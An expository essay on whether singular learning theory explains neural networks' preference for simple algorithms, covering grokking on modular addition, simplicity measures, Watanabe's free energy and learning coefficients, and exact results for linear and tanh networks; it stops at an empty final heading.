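# Does singular learning theory show that neural networks prefer simple algorithms?

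## What does it mean to say that neural networks prefer simple algorithms?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed to describe learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour, including neural networks. A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs match a set of examples. A network can usually express many functions that match the examples, and most of those functions would do badly on new cases, yet training tends to arrive at one that does well. Some researchers think singular learning theory explains why. They argue that the successful settings carry out simple procedures, that simple procedures leave many weights free to vary, and that learning favours settings with that freedom.

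"Prefer" here describes which solutions training reaches most often among those that fit the training data. It does not mean that the network weighs alternatives.

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman hypothesizes that deep learning searches for simple algorithms built from parts, and he turns to singular learning theory to help make this idea precise. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, agrees that networks favour simple functions but denies that the theory explains why. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) doubt that calling a solution simple explains its success at all.

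### The generalisation puzzle

A model generalises when it does about as well on new data as on its training data. Classical learning theory derives guarantees of this from the model's capacity, which is the flexibility of the whole collection of functions it can express. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that capacity is finite if and only if, whatever the source of the data, training error on a large enough sample will probably be close to true error for every function in the collection at once. Smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Statisticians therefore advised keeping models small or penalising complicated ones, since a model that can fit anything will also fit noise.

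Neural networks can do well even when they have far more parameters than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The classifier had 1,649,402 parameters, more than 27 for every photograph. With the correct labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and between 86% and 89% on the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the network again without retuning anything. It still reached 100% on the training images but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

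The architecture and the number of parameters were the same for both kinds of label, so neither can by itself explain the success on the true labels. The usual safeguards against overfitting do not explain it either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off random cropping of the images and weight decay (which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero), test accuracy on the true labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

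The classical theorems still hold, but they give no useful guarantee for models as flexible as these. Skalse points out that a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should generalise very poorly, whereas a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits will classify new digits well. Something must favour the functions that generalise over the more numerous ones that fit the same data but generalise poorly.

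### Weights, functions and priors

The parameter space is the set of all settings of the weights, so a network with a million weights has a parameter space of a million dimensions. Each setting θ gives a function f_θ from inputs to outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes θ to f_θ. The architecture fixes this map, which is many-to-one. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

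Before seeing data, a Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter space. Through the parameter-function map, the prior also gives each function f a probability P(f), called its prior mass, which is the total probability of all the parameter settings that compute f. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated prior mass for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output by drawing weights at random millions of times and counting how often each of the 2^128 possible functions came up.

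Once data arrive, the learner moves to a posterior: it multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability which that setting gave to the data, and rescales. If the labels contain no noise and the learner insists on a perfect fit, the result is very plain:

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(U) if f fits the data, and 0 otherwise,

where P(U) is the total prior mass of all the functions that fit. Two functions that both fit keep the odds they had at the start.

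An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one solution over another when both fit the training data. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure. For the idealised learner in the formula, the inductive bias comes entirely from P(f), which is determined by the prior over weights and the parameter-function map. In practice, engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Whether gradient descent has the same bias as a Bayesian learner is a separate question.

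### Addition modulo a prime

The running example in this literature is a toy problem, addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

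A lookup table fits the training pairs: store about 3,800 answers and return them on request. It has nothing to offer on any other pair. A trigonometric algorithm fits them too, and this is what Nanda and colleagues found when they took the trained network apart:

1. Turn a into the two numbers cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b likewise, where w_k = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. Each input is now a position on a circle.
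2. Add the angles. The cosine of a sum of two angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines, and a similar rule gives the sine, so multiplying and adding the numbers from step 1 yields the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b).
3. For every candidate answer c, compute cos(w_k(a+b−c)). This takes its largest value, 1, when c is correct.
4. Add up these scores over the different k and choose the c with the highest total.

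The wrapping at 113 needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number carries it round the circle a whole number of times. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and one alone would work badly. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, but at k = 35 it scores −0.99, so its summed score is clearly lower than the right answer's. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose significantly. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

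The network learns this algorithm late. It memorises the training data during the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric machinery forms in the weights between then and pass 9,400, while performance on the test pairs remains poor. Test accuracy jumps to nearly 100% only over the next few thousand passes, as the remains of the memorised solution disappear. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported such delays in *Grokking* and gave them that name. In their example, they trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half.

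Since the network already fitted its training pairs almost perfectly, a better fit can hardly have driven the change. Weight decay is a likely cause. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without it or some other regulariser, and the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. However, Power and colleagues ran their division example without weight decay. So weight decay is not always necessary, but where it is used, we cannot tell from the example whether the network has a preference for simple algorithms or for small weights.

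The delay in grokking is weak evidence about algorithms. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which has no hidden layers where an algorithm could form. Modular addition matters here because researchers can read the final algorithm from the weights.

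### Simple functions and simple algorithms

The table of training answers and the trigonometric algorithm compute different functions, since they disagree on the unseen pairs. A learner that ends with the trigonometric algorithm might therefore be biased towards simple functions but not towards simple algorithms. A complete table of all 12,769 answers would compute the same function as the trigonometric algorithm, but storing every answer is not a simple way to compute that simple function. Because the function is the same, only a bias towards simple algorithms would favour the trigonometric algorithm over the complete table.

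Real networks also differ in how they compute the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. With ordinary attention, the component through which a transformer combines its inputs, the network added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock. With attention held constant it did something else, the Pizza: it averaged the two positions on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle, and worked out the answer from the slice in which that point lay. The Clock has to multiply its inputs together. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy for the simple units in such a network to produce. For one frequency the scores are

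- Clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The extra factor does not involve c, so it changes the margin by which the best answer wins but not the ranking of the answers. The factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, and the network compensates by running several Pizzas at different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

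It is hard to say whether the Clock or the Pizza is simpler, or even whether they are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out one abstract algorithm, in which the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and combining these sets leaves a single answer. If so, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in implementation, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. Anyone who claims that networks prefer simple algorithms therefore has to say how much implementation detail counts as part of the algorithm.

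### Measures of simplicity

People who call a solution simple usually have one of the following in mind.

| Measure | What it counts | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Length of the shortest program that produces the function on a fixed universal computer (Kolmogorov complexity) | A function |
| Circuit size | Elementary logical operations in the smallest circuit that computes the function | A function |
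| Effective parameters | Directions in which a change of weights still matters; the learning coefficient of singular learning theory refines this count | A setting of the weights |
| Robustness | How far the weights can move before the loss rises noticeably | A setting of the weights |

Program length and circuit size can also describe an algorithm, if we measure the particular program or circuit in use instead of the smallest possible one.

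These measures often agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of a function's complexity in their small network, including how well its table of outputs compresses and the size of the smallest logical expression for it. The measures all correlated, though they differed in which regularities they picked up. But they can also disagree. "The first function in dictionary order that no small circuit computes" is a short description of a function that needs a large circuit. Similarly, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 takes one line of algebra to write, but the networks of Power and colleagues only memorised their training examples, even when those made up 95% of the table. Counting parameters can mislead as well. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α, but can match any pattern of pluses and minuses on any number of suitably placed points.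 Robustness can also mislead, because in many networks multiplying the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the function unchanged but makes the loss far more sensitive to some of the weights.

How simple an algorithm looks depends partly on the language used to describe it. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, and researchers took their algorithm to be less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with frequencies suited to multiplication and found a sparse, readable method that uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more generally that any single hypothesis can be made short or long by changing the encoding. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual solution to generalisation in the way that capacity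 theorems do for whole collections. The nearest candidates, bounds for compressible models, are tight only when the chosen prior already favours solutions that fit the data.

### Murfet's two questions

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, replied to Skalse's post by dividing the generalisation puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when Occam's razor is traditionally read as penalising every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular, out of all possible overparameterised models, generalise well on the data people give them.

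A theorem about every model in a broad class can explain how generalisation is possible, but it cannot by itself explain why neural networks succeed with natural data, because it also holds for models in the class that generalise badly. Murfet thinks that singular learning theory comes close to settling how generalisation is possible, subject to several conditions, including that results about unlimited data carry over to real datasets. He and Skalse agree that the theory's existing results are far from explaining why neural networks succeed with natural data.

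## What does singular learning theory prove?

Watanabe's theorems concern a Bayesian learner whose model stays fixed while its data grow without limit. They relate the shape of the population loss near its minimum to the posterior probability of each region of parameter space and to how well the learner predicts new data. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Logarithms are natural throughout, so a probability of 1/2 means a loss of 0.69.

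### Regular and singular models

In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every setting. This matrix measures how quickly the model's probabilities change as the parameters move. It is positive definite when a small move in any direction changes the probabilities at a non-zero rate. A model that fails either condition is singular.

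A straight line fitted to scattered points is a regular model, since any change of slope or intercept gives a different line. The population loss forms a bowl around the best slope and intercept, rising with the square of the distance in every direction. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates at the bottom of the bowl and approaches a normal distribution, which much of classical statistics depends on.

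Neural networks are singular. For instance, if all the weights leaving a neuron are zero, the weights entering it can take any values without affecting the output. Mixture models and hidden Markov models are also singular, and Watanabe holds that models with layers or hidden variables generally are. The best parameter settings of such a model can form curves and surfaces that cross one another, and no quadratic bowl approximates the loss near a crossing.

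Some of this freedom is the same almost everywhere, such as the freedom to scale up the weights into a neuron and scale down the weights out of it. Murfet, whom Filan interviewed in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, finds such symmetries boring. If they were the only source of degeneracy, we could subtract them from the parameter count. He is more interested in how degeneracy varies from one region to another. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves more directions free than a neuron that contributes to the output.

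### The volume law

Let θ₀ be a setting with the lowest possible population loss, and write K(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ₀) for the excess population loss of any setting θ. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior on settings whose excess loss is below ε. Watanabe proved that, as ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters, d. When λ is small, V(ε) falls slowly as the tolerance tightens, so nearly optimal settings remain plentiful.

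Three small examples show where λ and m come from. In each, every parameter lies between −1 and 1 and the prior is uniform.

- **K = w².** The excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval is a share ε^(1/2) of the whole range, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- **K = w⁴.** The loss is flatter near zero, and w can lie anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The share is ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.
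- **K = (ab)².** The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the optimal settings form a cross. For the excess loss to be below ε, the product ab must be smaller in size than √ε. If a is itself smaller than √ε, any b will do; otherwise b must lie within √ε/|a| of zero. Adding up over all values of a gives V(ε) = √ε + ½√ε · log(1/ε). The part with the logarithm dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

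The table adds a regular model with two parameters for comparison.

| Excess loss | λ | m | Share of prior with K < 0.0001 | Share of prior with K < 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| (ab)² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |

Although (ab)² has two parameters, its share shrinks at roughly the same rate as the share for the one-parameter loss w². We could not have predicted this by counting free directions, because at the centre of the cross we can move a or b freely but not both at once.

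When the loss is a sum of terms that share no parameters, the terms' learning coefficients add, as Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of eight squares. Each square contributes 1/2 and the two unused parameters contribute nothing, so the learning coefficient λ is 4.

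For less convenient losses, we use the resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It guarantees that we can cover the optimal settings with patches and choose new coordinates u₁, …, u_d in each, so that the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d). The change of coordinates stretches volume, which brings in a factor |u₁|^(h₁) · … · |u_d|^(h_d). For each coordinate that appears in the loss, we compute (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest value in any patch is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value in a single patch.

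Watanabe applies the method to a tiny neural network with three parameters and excess loss K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. One patch replaces c with a new coordinate t, where c = ab(bt − 1). Then ab + c = ab²t, and the loss becomes a²b⁴(t² + 1). The factor t² + 1 is never zero, so it does not affect the exponents. A small step in t changes c by ab² times as much, so the volume factor is |a|·b². Coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and coordinate b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a lower value, so λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

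Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify a nearly optimal setting each time the tolerated error is halved, once that error is small. They also prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. This removes the objection to robustness based on rescaling the weights around a neuron, because such rescaling can multiply V(ε) by a bounded factor but does not change the exponent.

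### The free energy formula

The free energy of a Bayesian learner with n examples is

F_n = −log ∫ e^(−n L_n(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

where φ is the prior and L_n is the training loss. The factor e^(−n L_n(θ)) is the probability that the setting θ gives to the whole sample, and the integral averages this probability over the prior. Watanabe's central theorem gives the free energy for large n:

F_n = n L_n(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

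The remainder R_n is random, but it stays of constant order as n grows.

The volume law explains the form of this result. The integral weights a setting with excess loss K(θ) by about e^(−nK(θ)) relative to θ₀. This factor is close to 1 when K(θ) is well below 1/n, and negligible when K(θ) is many times 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−n L_n(θ₀)) times V(1/n), the prior share of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the optimum. Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives the terms in λ and m.

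This sketch ignores sampling noise, the random difference between training loss and population loss. The natural way of scaling that noise gives the undefined expression 0/0 near the optimal settings. Watanabe shows that the noise is well behaved in Hironaka's coordinates and affects only the constant-order remainder.

In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to n L_n + (d/2) log n. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 as a score for comparing models. It adds ½ log n for every parameter, even one that has no effect on the model's output. The image classifier of Zhang and colleagues had 1.65 million parameters and CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so its BIC penalty would be about 8.9 million. Guessing among the ten classes has a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000, so guessing would get a far better BIC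 score than a network that fits every label and classifies most new images correctly.

BIC's derivation assumes many more examples than parameters, a condition this example does not meet. But even with more data, BIC would not be correct for a singular model, where λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. The multiplicity matters far less than λ because its term grows only as log log n, which rises from 1.9 at a thousand examples to 2.6 at a million.

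### The generalisation error

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Let G_n be the excess loss of this averaged prediction on new data, relative to θ₀. Its expected value over random samples is

E[G_n] = λ/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

The free energy formula suggests why. F_(n+1) − F_n is the learner's loss when it predicts example n + 1 from the first n. With each new example, n L_n(θ₀) grows by L(θ₀) on average, and λ log n grows by about λ/n. This is not a proof, because the remainder might change by more than λ/n from one n to the next. Watanabe therefore derives the result directly from the posterior.

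With 10,000 examples, the expected excess loss is about 0.05 for λ = 500 and about 0.005 for λ = 50. A regular model with λ = 50 has 100 parameters, but a singular one could have a million. Murfet asks how an overparameterised model can generalise at all. The theory's main contribution to answering this is to show that the error depends on λ, which can stay small when the parameter count d is large.

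The result is about an average over the posterior, whereas test error in machine learning usually means the error of one trained network, as Murfet acknowledged to Filan. The two errors can differ a lot. Under an extra condition on the singularities, Watanabe gives the excess loss of the single setting that fits the training data best as 1/(2n) times the largest squared value that a random fluctuation takes on the set of optimal settings. The fluctuation can be large in more places when that set is bigger, so degeneracy that helps the Bayesian average may harm the best single fit.

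### Conditions

The theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. They also assume that the model stays fixed as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity, so they do not cover a network that grows along with its training set. Finally, they assume the exact Bayesian posterior, not training by gradient descent.

The parameters must lie in a bounded region, and the model's log-probabilities must be analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces them near every point. Hironaka's theorem relies on analyticity. The common ReLU unit, which computes max(0, x), has a corner at zero, so a network of ReLUs does not automatically qualify. Lau and colleagues point out, however, that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that most can be relaxed case by case.

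The prior must be smooth and give weight to the optimal settings. Its exact form then has no effect on λ, but the condition excludes some well-regarded priors, such as Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at the singularities. Statisticians use Jeffreys' prior because it does not depend on how they parameterize the model. According to Watanabe, λ is at least d/2 with this prior, and singular models lose their advantage.

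The most doubtful condition for real data is "relatively finite variance". It requires the log-ratio of the probabilities that θ₀ and θ give to an example to have an average square of at most a constant times K(θ). This always holds if the model is regular, or if the truth is realisable, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. It can fail when a singular model only approximates the truth, and Watanabe warns that the free energy then behaves differently. No one expects a network to reproduce the distribution of real photographs or text exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is in their experiments on real data.

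### A contest between two regions

The volume law also applies to a small neighbourhood of one local minimum of the population loss. Lau and colleagues call the resulting exponent the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Each neighbourhood has its own free energy, and the difference between two free energies gives the posterior odds. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the log odds of region B against region A as

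log [P(B)/P(A)] ≈ n (L_A − L_B) + (λ_A − λ_B) log n

where L_A and L_B are the training losses at the two minima.

Suppose B is more accurate than A, with a loss 0.01 lower, but more complex, with a learning coefficient 20 higher. The log odds for B are then 0.01n − 20 log n.

| Examples (n) | Gain from accuracy, 0.01n | Penalty for complexity, 20 log n | Log odds for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | −128 |
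| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | −84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about 0 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 206 | +94 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | +770 |

A has nearly all the probability until n approaches 20,000, then quickly loses it to B. The odds are roughly 100 to 1 against B at 19,300 examples and roughly 100 to 1 in its favour at 20,300. In a real case the crossing point would be less certain, because the formula omits constant terms and the gap in training loss varies from sample to sample. If the constant terms differed by 10 between the two regions, the crossing would move by about 1,100 examples.

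With many regions, several such jumps can occur, each to a more complex and more accurate solution. With little data, a Bayesian learner may therefore favour a solution because it is more degenerate, even though it has higher loss on the whole distribution. Given enough data, the learner always favours the solution with lower loss, however large the gap in λ, because n grows faster than log n.

Here n is the number of examples, not training steps. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, because grokking happens while the dataset stays the same. The jumps in the posterior therefore do not by themselves explain when a network groks.

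### What the theorem ranks

For large n, λ determines which of two regions is favoured only if their losses are equal. The odds in favour of the more degenerate region, which has the smaller λ, then grow as a power of n. If the gap in λ is 20, doubling the data multiplies these odds by 2^20, or about a million. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes this as the theory's version of the slogan that learning prefers simpler solutions, with "simpler" meaning a smaller λ. Showing that a small λ goes with a simple algorithm in any other sense would need a separate argument.

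In the realisable case, K(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's distribution, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are the same. All settings with minimal population loss therefore make the same predictions on the data distribution. They can differ in how they compute those predictions and in what they output for inputs that the distribution never produces. So among these settings, λ ranks different ways of computing the same predictions.

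Suppose a network is learning addition modulo 113, with all 12,769 pairs equally likely, and can represent the correct answers exactly by either the trigonometric algorithm or a complete lookup table. Both have minimal population loss. If the settings for one of them have a lower λ, the posterior odds shift towards those settings as n grows. A table of only the 3,800 or so training answers fails on the other pairs, so it has a higher population loss, and its posterior probability approaches zero as n grows, whatever its λ.

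If the truth is not realisable, two settings could have the same population loss and still make different predictions. Watanabe assumes this does not happen, and the theorem requires that assumption. In such a tie, one setting would usually fit the sample better by chance. Its advantage in total training loss would typically be of order √n, which grows faster than λ log n, so chance variation in the sample would determine which setting was favoured.

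The generalisation puzzle is about a different choice, among the many functions that fit the 3,800 training pairs. The theorem does not rank these functions by λ, because they differ in population loss. In the limit of infinite data, which the theorem describes, only the correct function still fits. With 3,800 examples and no noise in the labels, the odds between the functions that fit are the same as they were under the prior.

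We could use λ to rank these functions if we treated the 3,800 training pairs as the entire data distribution, because every function that fits them would then have minimal loss. But the λ/n result would then apply only to the error on further draws from those pairs, not to the error on the rest of the addition table.

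## Why would degenerate solutions be simple ones?

Watanabe's theorems do not mention algorithms. To get from them to the claim that neural networks prefer simple algorithms that generalise, we need four premises:

1. When two regions of parameter space have the same population loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data favours the one with the lower λ. This is a theorem, under conditions such as independent examples and an exact posterior.
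2. A lower λ means more degeneracy. The volume law establishes this, if we measure degeneracy by how slowly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks.
3. In neural networks, a more degenerate setting carries out a simpler algorithm. This is a conjecture, with proofs of related results for a few small classes of network.
4. Simpler algorithms generalise better. This is also a conjecture, and partly one about the world. Skalse accepts it, but says that it rests on real data tending to come from simple sources, which mathematics cannot establish.

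If "simple" meant "having a low λ", premise 3 would be trivial and premise 4 would follow from the λ/n result, at least for a Bayesian average. But we could no longer use the conclusion to tell whether a network adds angles or looks up answers. For the argument to be about algorithms, "simple" has to mean something we could judge without knowing λ, such as having a short program or few working parts.

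### Spare parts

The main reason to link degeneracy with simplicity is that a network that does a simple task doesn't need all its parts, and the weights of the unused parts can vary without changing its output.

Some leftover neurons are dead, meaning they never fire. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the example of a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1) when the inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative. We can change its outgoing weight to anything, and its incoming weights by a fair amount, without affecting the network's output, so the neuron adds nothing to λ.

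Neurons that use the smooth function tanh have no such "off" region. In a network with one input x and one output, where each neuron contributes a·tanh(bx) to the output, a neuron in use adds 1/2 to λ for each of its two weights, or 1 in total. A spare neuron contributes nothing if either a or b is zero. When both are small, it contributes about abx, so the loss grows as (ab)². This is the cross-shaped example from the volume law, so a spare neuron adds only 1/2 to λ.

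A spare neuron can also duplicate a working one. If two neurons have the same incoming weight, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. If the incoming weights then differ by a small amount δ, adjusting their average makes up for most of the change. The remaining error is proportional to δ², so the loss grows as δ⁴, and the duplicate adds only 1/4 to λ.

In a ReLU network with one input, each neuron adds a bend to the graph of the function, and bends can cancel. If one neuron computes max(0, x − t) and another computes max(0, t − x), the first minus the second is x − t, a straight line with no bend at t. We can then change t without changing the network's function, as long as we adjust the constant that the network adds to its output. A participant in the discussion of Skalse's post used bends that cancel to argue that simpler functions have more degeneracy, and expected conditional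 statements, loops and other building blocks of algorithms to have similar effects on the loss.

Dead neurons, duplicate neurons and hidden bends occur only at some settings of the weights, so they can make one solution more degenerate than another. But these examples show only that a network doing a simple job has free weights, while the argument depends on the converse, that a network with many free weights is doing a simple job. The converse would be false if complicated algorithms could be degenerate for other reasons, as they can in some models that are not neural networks.

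### Three neurons or four

Another participant in the same discussion used these mechanisms to sketch a proof. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and we fit the data with a network that has four. At the best settings, the extra neuron can duplicate another neuron or contribute nothing to the output. If a network with four hidden neurons generated the data, the best settings have no such freedom. So λ is lower when the network that generated the data is simpler, provided that we count a narrower network as simpler.

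*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on λ that match Aoyagi's earlier exact values for tanh networks with one input and one output. For such a network with four neurons, λ is 4, half the number of weights, when the source also has four. When the source has three, λ is 3.25, with 3 from the working neurons and 1/4 from the duplicate. A silent spare neuron would give 3.5, but λ takes the lowest value available.

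The saving grows with the number of spare neurons. Kurumadani compares the calculation to shopping. Each incoming weight of a spare neuron is one unit of money, and the goods are the powers of the input that tanh can produce (x, x³, x⁵ and so on). There is one of each, and its price is its exponent. With 100 spare neurons we can buy exactly ten items, because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. Each item adds 1/2 to λ, so a network of 103 neurons fitted to data from a three-neuron source has λ = 3 + 5 = 8, while half its number of weights is 103.

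Skalse asked whether the sketch assumes that the bias of neural networks matches the world. Its proposer replied that it instead assumes that small networks describe the process behind the data well. Skalse thinks the two assumptions are equivalent if we also assume that networks favour functions that small networks can compute, and he thinks this extra assumption is not hard to justify.

### A product of two matrices

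Mathematicians know λ exactly for linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. With two matrices A and B, the network maps an input x to BAx. A natural measure of BA's simplicity is its rank, the number of independent directions it passes on. A matrix of rank 0 sends every input to zero, while a 10×10 matrix of rank 10 loses no information.

Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the two-matrix case in 2005, and Aoyagi gives a formula for any number of matrices. It assumes that the true function is also linear and that the network can represent it. For two d×d matrices and a target of rank r, the formula reduces to

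λ = r(2d − r)/2 + 3(d − r)²/8, plus 1/8 if d − r is odd.

The first term is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank r. The rest comes from the hidden dimensions that the target does not need. The table gives λ for 10×10 targets and three network shapes.

| Rank of target | Two matrices, hidden width 10 | Two matrices, hidden width 20 | Ten matrices, all 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 50 | 27.5 |
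| 5 | 47 | 50 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half the number of weights | 100 | 200 | 500 |

At hidden width 10, λ is at most half the value we would get by counting parameters. Most of this reduction comes from a symmetry that exists whatever the target, so it has nothing to do with simplicity. We can always apply an invertible matrix to the hidden layer and undo it in B, which leaves 100 of the 200 directions free and by itself lowers λ from 100 to 50.

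The further fall to 37.5 at rank 0 does come from the simplicity of the target. Suppose A writes to five of the hidden dimensions and B reads only the other five, so that BA = 0. A has rank 5 and therefore 75 free parameters, and B has 50 more, which makes 125 free directions. The remaining 75 directions each add 1/2 to λ, for a total of 37.5.

At hidden width 20, λ no longer depends on the rank. A can copy the full input into ten of the hidden dimensions, and B must then map that copy to the right output, which imposes 100 conditions whatever the target. No other arrangement leaves more freedom, even when the target is zero. Adding layers makes λ depend more on the rank. With ten matrices, λ at rank 0 is 27.5 and stays there however many more we add, while λ at rank 10 remains 50. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) reports that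 λ can also fall with depth in tiny networks with polynomial units. So even in linear networks, whether a low λ goes with a low rank depends on the shape of the network.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated λ by sampling in trained linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. For rank r, the theory predicts λ = 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r². The hidden width always equalled r, so these networks had no spare dimensions. The result supports the part of the formula that comes from the symmetry present in all such networks, but it does not test whether spare dimensions add little to λ.

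The exact results also compare different targets, whereas a preference for simple algorithms would be a preference among solutions to the same data. All settings that compute the same matrix have the same rank, so Watanabe's theorem about regions of equal loss doesn't favour one rank over another here. The table measures how much of the prior lies near each target, so the bias it shows is towards simple functions rather than simple algorithms. At hidden width 10, each time we make the tolerance ten times stricter, the share near a rank-0 target grows by a factor of 10^12.5, or about three trillion, relative to the share near a rank-10 target.

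### Beyond linear networks

For networks with one hidden layer and several inputs, Kurumadani gives only upper bounds on λ, which can be loose. For two 10×10 matrices and a target of rank 0, the bound is 50 and the true value is 37.5. Upper bounds can confirm that spare neurons add little to λ, but they cannot show that complicated solutions have a high λ, which the argument also needs.

The bounds assume that a smaller network of the same kind generated the data. They cover many smooth activation functions, but their conditions on the inputs suit continuous quantities, so discrete inputs, such as the symbols in modular addition, need separate treatment. Aoyagi extends the exact approach to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives a procedure that finds λ for any polynomial loss with rational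 coefficients, but only for models with two parameters. For transformers, researchers rely on estimates.

λ also belongs to a model and a target together, not to the model alone. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, point out that this makes it awkward to use for choosing the rank of a matrix, because λ depends on the rank that we are trying to find.

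### What the defenders claim

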